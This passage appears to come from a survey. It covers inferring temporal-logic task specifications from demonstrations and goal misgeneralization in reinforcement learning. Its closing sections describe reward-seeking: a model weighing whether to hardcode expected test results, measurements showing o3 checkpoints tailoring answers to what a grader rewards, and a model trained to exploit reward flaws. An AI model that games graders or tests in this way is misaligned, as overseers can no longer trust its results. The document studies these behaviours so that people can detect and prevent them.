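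Doubling is a crude substitute for counting traces. The hazard ban excludes 15 of every 16 four-step traces, while the delivery requirement excludes fewer than a fifth of the traces that remain, yet each clause gets the same factor of 2. The advantage is that the learner no longer needs dozens of demonstrations before it includes the delivery requirement, but an accidental ordering rule also gets the same factor each time it holds.

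The researchers compared this with a likelihood that treats all formulas that fit a demonstration equally. The posterior is then little more than the prior restricted to the version space. In a simulated task where an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order and avoid five threats, the learner using the equal likelihood gave high probability to simple, uninformative formulas. As demonstrations accumulated, the number of formulas in the posterior fell with the doubling likelihood but not with the equal one.

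With doubling, the learner did well on two further simulated tasks, each with five places to visit. When three of the places had to be visited in a set order, the learner ranked the true formula among the five most probable after ten or more demonstrations. When no order was required, it ranked the true formula as the most probable.

On the real dinner table, the inferred formulas were over 90% similar to the true one, where similarity is the number of clauses two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either. A formula this similar can still let a robot stack the dishes wrongly. The true formula has twelve clauses: eight for placing the pieces, three for the order of the stacked dishes and one that bans touching the centrepiece. A formula that lacked only the clause requiring the small plate to go down before the bowl would be 92% similar.

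### Four ways to satisfy a belief

A robot with probabilities for several formulas still needs to decide what counts as success. Shah and colleagues define four criteria:

- *Most likely*: satisfy the single most probable formula.
- *Maximum coverage*: satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever their probabilities.
- *Minimum regret*: satisfy formulas with the greatest total probability.
- *Chance constrained*: ignore the least probable formulas, up to a total probability of δ, and apply minimum regret to the rest.

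They tested three of these on the dinner-table task, using a belief over 25 formulas learned from 30 demonstrations. The true formula was only the fourth most probable. The table shows results from 20,000 simulated runs for each setting.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Automaton states | Rule violations | Different orders produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3025 | 3 | 1962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 5 | 4253 |
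| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 13 | 4882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most probable formula lacked one of the required orderings, and the robot that followed it broke a rule about half the time. On a physical arm, there were violations in 8 of 20 runs with this formula and none under the other settings. Using three formulas instead of one nearly eliminated the violations, with an automaton less than twice as large. This is good evidence for keeping a few formulas, at least when they hold most of the probability.

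Caution also made the robot less flexible. Under minimum regret, it used fewer than a third of the 6720 valid orders, presumably because it obeyed rules that appear only in the wrong formulas.

Maximum coverage has the same weakness as an unweighted vote, because its result depends on how many versions of the same requirement are among the candidate formulas. In an example from Shah and colleagues, one formula with probability 0.8 requires a visit to a certain place, and two formulas with a combined probability of 0.2 forbid it. An agent that maximises coverage satisfies the two less probable formulas and avoids the place. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when each formula comes from a different expert, and minimum regret when a learner has inferred the formulas from demonstrations.

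None of the four criteria accounts for how bad a violation would be. If the hazard ban has a probability of 10% and the only run that satisfies the formulas that share the other 90% crosses the hazard zone, a robot that minimises regret goes through it.

### Letting the formulas vote on what to do

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees one correct answer to each of many questions and must then answer new questions. A question may have many correct answers, and the learner needs to give only one. For a robot, each building could be a question and each acceptable run in that building a correct answer.

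They show that maximum likelihood, which chooses whatever makes the demonstrations most probable, can fail with only two hypotheses. Under the first, 0 is the only correct answer to every question, while under the second, 0 and 1 are both correct. If the first is true, every demonstration is a 0, which fits both hypotheses equally well. The learner can then reproduce the demonstrated answers perfectly and still answer 1 to every new question.

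One could assume instead that the demonstrator picks at random among the correct answers, which makes narrower hypotheses more likely. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail too, however many demonstrations the learner sees. Suppose the right hypothesis accepts 101 answers to a question, a wrong one accepts 100, and they share only the answer the demonstrator always gives. Maximum likelihood selects the wrong hypothesis because it is narrower. A learner that then picks one of that hypothesis's 100 answers at random is right 1% of the time.

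The alternative is to keep every consistent hypothesis instead of selecting one. A simple version gives the answer that the largest number of consistent hypotheses accept. The formula "true" accepts every answer, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen.

Suppose the mail robot has seen only the two original demonstrations, and a blocked corridor prevents it from delivering the mail in two steps. Five of the seven formulas accept a delivery after three steps, ({m}, {}, {}, {d}), and only three accept an idle run, so the robot delivers the mail.

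Voting works much less well for judging a run that somebody else has proposed. After the prompt delivery, a vote among the five remaining formulas would accept ({m}, {h}, {d}, {}) by three to two, because the run satisfies "true", F m and F(m ∧ F d). When the robot chooses its own run, a safe delivery satisfies these three formulas too, so the choice depends on the other two.

The simple vote can be slow to learn. With K hypotheses, it makes at most K − 1 mistakes, but in some classes it makes nearly half that many. Joshi and colleagues get a far better bound by giving every hypothesis a weight of 1 at the start and choosing the answer with the most weight behind it. After each answer, the learner sees a correct one, though not whether its own was correct, and updates the weights:

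- A hypothesis that rejects the demonstrated answer drops to zero.
- A hypothesis that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's answer doubles its weight.
- A hypothesis that accepts both keeps its weight.

The learner's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrated one, so the update removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never rises. The correct hypothesis's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total of K, so the learner makes at most log₂ K mistakes.

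With the 5.1 million candidates in Roy and Huang's largest test, the method would make at most 22 mistakes. If the robot could propose three runs each time and needed only one to be acceptable, a version of the method would make at most 11.

A straightforward implementation must store and update a weight for every hypothesis, which takes time and memory proportional to K. The bound also counts all mistakes equally, so any of the 22 could be a trip through the hazard zone. The method produces a way of choosing answers, not a formula that a person can read. Joshi and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable because recovering the underlying standard of correctness is harder than acting well and may be impossible from demonstrations alone.

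### One conservative formula

A learner can also combine the candidates into one formula that accepts only the traces they all accept. This is the same intersection used earlier to break ties, so it never accepts a bad trace if the correct formula is among the candidates. People can read the combined formula, and a planner can use it like any other. Chou and colleagues apply a similar idea to points in space, planning only with those whose classification is certain.

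However, it may be too long for the hypothesis class. Ben-David and colleagues show that requiring a learner to choose a hypothesis from its class can make learning impossible. In their setting, the learner sees only random successes but must classify both successful and failed traces.

Take the mail robot's class without the seventh formula, and suppose every demonstration is a hazard-free delivery with the two-step delay. Half the traces that the learner must later judge are more deliveries of this sort. The other half are copies of one unacceptable trace, which depends on the task:

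- If the task is G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d), the unacceptable trace is the idle run. G(m → XX d) wrongly accepts it.
- If the task is G(m → XX d), the unacceptable trace is a prompt delivery. The other five formulas in the class all wrongly accept it.

The demonstrations are identical in both cases, so more of them would not help. Whichever formula the learner chooses will misclassify half the traces in one of the two cases. The conjunction of G ¬h ∧ F(m ∧ F d) and G(m → XX d) misclassifies no traces in either case.

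A learner can sometimes choose a consistent hypothesis at random instead of using the conjunction. Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed while outputting only hypotheses from its class exactly when the class meets two conditions. First, the class must have finite VC dimension, a standard measure of its richness. Second, for any set of successes, the learner must be able to pick randomly among the consistent hypotheses so that any given doubtful item is very unlikely to be accepted. This works in some infinite classes, where the learner can spread its errors over a huge number of items. They also construct a class in which only a randomised learner succeeds.

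Choosing a formula at random does not solve the problem when the class is finite. If the class has K formulas, at least one is chosen with probability 1/K or more. The chance of accepting a doubtful trace can therefore be made arbitrarily small only if that formula accepts no doubtful traces, which means the class must already contain the combined formula. Classes with a size limit often don't contain it, as the mail robot's ties showed.

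The remedy is simple in LTLf, because the conjunction of two formulas is also a formula. The learner can apply the size limit only to the candidates and return their conjunction even if it exceeds the limit. In the mail example, no candidate is larger than 9, and the conjunction has size 12.

However, the combined formula includes the two-step delay. When the corridor is blocked, the robot therefore has no acceptable plan under that formula, but it can deliver the mail under the vote.

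### Producing acceptable runs without knowing the task

Gold's theorem rules out identifying every LTLf formula from successes, but an agent may not need to identify the formula. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) keep Gold's endless sequence of positive examples, but after each example the learner must produce a member of the target language that it has not yet seen, instead of identifying the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always does so. They prove that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of infinite languages, which covers every LTLf formula with infinitely many satisfying traces.

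The learner can do this by putting the formulas in a list. A formula is critical if it fits the examples so far and its language lies inside that of every earlier formula that fits. The examples eventually rule out every earlier formula that rejects a trace the target accepts, and the target is critical from then on. Any critical formula further down the list then accepts only traces that the target accepts. The learner can therefore look a little further down the list each time and produce a new trace from the last critical formula it finds, without ever learning which formula is the target.

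The learner may produce traces from an ever smaller part of the target language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces valid but repetitive output. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) shows how weak the definition is with an example. If every string is valid, a learner that produces only even-length strings satisfies it, although it misses infinitely many valid ones. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) credits Charikar and Pabbaraju with establishing a trade-off between validity and breadth, and with characterising the classes in which a learner can generate exhaustively.

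This result is less useful for a robot than for a program that writes sentences. In the original building, the robot could repeat a demonstration. It needs a new run when changes to the building make the demonstrated ones impossible, and that run must be possible in the changed building. The theorem guarantees some acceptable new trace, but the robot may not be able to follow it, since it could pass through a wall. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove a version in which the learner is given the beginning of a string and completes it. That is closer to a robot that must finish a task from its current state, but a robot doesn't control everything that happens in the rest of the run.

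The learner also cannot detect when its outputs have become reliable. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) describes how the algorithm generates invalid strings before it generates only valid ones. A person can delete an invalid sentence, but the robot's early mistakes would take it through the hazard zone. The theorem does not help a monitor, because a monitor has to judge runs that others choose.

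The guarantee is stronger for a finite class, such as formulas up to a size limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for such a class, a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for the learner to keep producing new valid strings forever, although it may not be enough to identify the target. Some groups of formulas may share only finitely many traces. Once there are more distinct demonstrations than traces in the largest of these finite overlaps, the formulas that still fit must share infinitely many traces. The target is one of these formulas, so it accepts all the shared traces.

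A robot that executes only runs accepted by every candidate formula will therefore never run out of new runs in theory, but a blocked corridor can make all of them impossible.

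## The same ambiguity in trained agents that pursue the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, here a neural network, by making actions that led to reward more likely, usually without writing its goal down as a formula. If two goals coincide throughout training, the agent may learn to pursue the one nobody intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization when the agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it can be more dangerous than ordinary incompetence, because a capable agent can do far more damage than one that gets stuck.

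### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1000 steps, and only the coin earns a reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

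Success rates can hide that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, because it sometimes hits the coin on its way. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that its agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

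Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Rohin Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level, and their agent still learned to collect coins anywhere.

### Formulas that agree on every training run

Let c mean that the character is touching the coin, and e that the character is at the right end of the level. The intended task is F c, but the agent behaves as if the task were F e. In training, c and e become true at the same step, so F c, F e, F(c ∨ e) and F(c ∧ e) are all equivalent on the reachable traces. The formulas differ only when the coin is somewhere else, as the following table shows for a coin in the middle of the level.

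| Formula | Size | Collects the coin, which ends the level | Jumps over the coin and runs to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| F c | 2 | satisfied | violated |
| F e | 2 | violated | satisfied |
| F(c ∨ e) | 4 | satisfied | satisfied |
| F(c ∧ e) | 4 | violated | violated |

The successful training runs are the positive examples, and the goals that would have earned full reward are the consistent formulas. None of the usual preferences selects F c. A preference for smaller formulas does not separate it from F e, which is the same size. A preference for the most specific formula selects F(c ∧ e), which is impossible to satisfy when the coin is in the middle. Comparing the agent with random play on the training levels gives all four formulas the same score.

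A neural network's inductive bias determines which of the possible goals it learns. This bias is the tendency of the network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that give more frequent feedback. For example, running right is presumably easier to learn than recognising a coin.

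Unlike a learner that sees only successful demonstrations, the CoinRun agent also learns from failures. A character that stands still for 1000 steps earns nothing, which rules out "true" as the goal. The four formulas in the table remain ambiguous only because the designers put the coin at the end of every training level, so every run that misses the coin also misses the end.

### Colours, keys and monsters

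Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the designer cared about shape or colour, and training did not distinguish between the two.

In another maze, the agent earned rewards only by opening chests, which required keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. "Collect all the keys" was never equivalent to the intended goal, but in training it was close enough to earn a high reward.

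Rohin Shah and colleagues describe a similar case on a grid. An agent earns a reward for each apple and a penalty when a monster catches it, and it can collect shields that protect it from monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

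The agent trained on short episodes had some evidence against its mistake, since apples earned rewards and shields never did. Its behavior also fell between the two goals: it gathered more shields than it should have, but still gathered some apples. A temporal formula is either consistent with a trace or not, so it describes this partial confusion badly.

An agent's own progress can also create the new setting. In another of their tests, an agent earned rewards by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both required more chopping. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. A learner that watches demonstrations can't change what the demonstrator does in this way.

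The closest match to formula inference involves prompting rather than reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknown variables, so the model had to ask for two values before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. All ten examples fit the rule "ask at least one question before answering", just as both mail-robot demonstrations fit the two-step delay.

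These cases show that goal misgeneralization happens, but not how often. Rohin Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of the cases to produce goal misgeneralization.

### How many distinguishing levels an agent needs

A formula learner that treats its labels as correct can reject F e after one level with the coin in the middle. A neural network may need many such levels, because training rarely finds the best possible policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when the wrong goal can persist through training.

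They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent could do as well as possible at the wrong goal and still do badly at the intended one. Suppose total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most 0.01 reward on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this agent. The result shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends again on inductive bias.

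To address this, they choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score. An adversary finds the levels where regret is high. An agent that ignores the coin has no regret on ordinary levels and high regret on distinguishing ones, so the adversary gives it more of the distinguishing levels. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case expected regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its expected score on any mixture of the available levels is within the same margin of the best expected score.

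They tested this in three mazes where a mouse pursues cheese or opens chests. With a fixed random mixture of levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal in two of the mazes when fewer than about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough for the mouse to learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, a few per cent was enough, so the threshold seems to depend heavily on the task.

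Choosing levels by regret usually lowered the threshold. The strongest version, which could compute the best possible score for each level, learned the intended goal with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000. In practice, a program often has to estimate that score from experience. One version that did so had biased estimates, which made it perform worse than the fixed mixture in the maze with keys and chests.

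An adversary can only select levels that already exist, so when none of the original levels was distinguishing, the method worked only if it could edit levels to create some that were. These levels play the same role as the second door in the robot example, except that the program creates them.

### What a neural network does not provide

Someone who infers a temporal formula can list the alternatives, and Rohin Shah and colleagues give an example in which this is also possible for a learned goal. An assistant watches Alice choose flights and assumes that she judges each one by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night. In fact, she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In both recorded choices, she takes a non-stop night flight and rejects flights with one stop.

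Let c, s and n be the weights for cost, stops and night flights. Her choices imply that

s ≤ 3c, s ≤ n − c and s ≤ n + c

Her true weights, c = −1, s = −5 and n = −3, satisfy all three inequalities. But so do c = 1, s = −5 and n = 2, which would make the assistant look for expensive night flights. If all weights between −1 and 1 are equally likely beforehand, about 17% of the combinations fit, and in 81% of those Alice prefers to pay more. The assistant could calculate this and ask her.

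A neural network has no comparable list of candidate goals. Rohin Shah and colleagues suggest training several networks, or keeping a probability distribution over networks, and asking a person when the networks disagree. They note that this has the familiar drawbacks of a version space, because waiting for all the networks to agree may be too cautious and averaging over them depends on the prior. A handful of networks might also share a bias and all run to the right.

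Researchers also cannot read a network's learned goal directly and can only guess at it from the network's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues considered two descriptions of their CoinRun agent's goal, "move right" and "move to the wall at the end", and tested them by letting the character pass through the wall. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

However, evidence from another part of the same network suggested a different goal. The agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave the highest values near the wall, and these values did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The question of which single formula the network had learned may therefore have no good answer.

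Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that compares how well the agent's runs fit the pursuit of some goal with how well they fit a policy that has no goal. The test can then assign probabilities to the possible goals, which makes it a form of specification inference with the agent as the demonstrator. It worked on a small grid where each goal was to reach a particular square, but they concede that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where it is also hard to say beforehand which goals are plausible.

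The remaining difference is that nobody chose the network's bias. A programmer who prefers short formulas can see and change how the program counts negations. With a network, researchers mostly discover the preference after training, as they did with the choice between yellow gems and red lines.

For language models, the bias also includes what the model does before reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy in which a trait of the actions, such as a style, correlated with their quality. The reward depended only on quality, but the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. If none of the available actions had the trait, training could not change how common it was. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* similarly describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics that depend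 on the starting model.

### When the wrong goal is the reward itself

The minimax-regret method assumes that rewards are correct on the distinguishing levels. That assumption cannot help against the goal of getting the reward. Let g mean that the grader (the program or model that assigns rewards) approves of an answer, and t that the answer does what the designers intended. If the grader is always right, F g and F t agree on every training run. If the grader makes a mistake, the two disagree, but the reward matches F g.

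F g therefore fits every label, just as "true" fits every successful demonstration, so no training run can refute it, however varied. Choosing levels by regret does not help either, since an agent that maximises the reward has zero regret.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of a model that considers cheating on a programming task by writing the expected test results into its code. The model reasons that a grader would probably notice, so it solves the task honestly. Its answer is the same as one from a model that never thought of cheating.

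Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two goals by changing what a model believes about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. For one copy, these stated that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then measured

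grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the other authority prefers them)

A positive gap means the model's choices tend to match the grader's taste. It matters that the two authorities disagree, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably infer that users shared it.

The researchers applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The gap tended to be larger in later versions, while the gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small. In two tests of honesty, the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early version's did. One late version answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number and shown a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers.

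The test also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers knew. For example, the average gap was 86 percentage points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards, compared with 33 for the original. These results make the test fairly convincing as a measure of reward-seeking. It is less clear how widely the trend during training applies. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the trend with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

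However, the method distinguishes only between goals the researchers thought to compare. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible, and a large grader gap may not distinguish between them.

### Why variety can favour the wrong goal

More varied training rules out narrow goals such as "run right", but it may also encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* suggests, based on a toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

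A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that each round of training in an environment doubles the weight of every strategy that works there. A different habit works in each environment, like running right, while reward-seeking works in all of them but starts with a millionth of the weight of each habit. After 40 rounds in a single environment, both strategies have doubled 40 times, so reward-seeking still has a millionth of the habit's weight. If we spread the 40 rounds evenly over ten environments, each habit doubles only 4 times, but reward-seeking still doubles 40 times and ends up with nearly 69,000 times the weight of any one habit.

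In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. That this happens in real models is a hypothesis, and a real model might find it harder to work out what each grader rewards than the calculation assumes.

If the graders are always right, the intended goal also works in every environment, so variety strengthens it as much as it strengthens reward-seeking. Which of the two ends up stronger then depends on their starting weights. Each environment with a faulty grader shifts the balance towards reward-seeking, and adding environments probably adds faulty graders.
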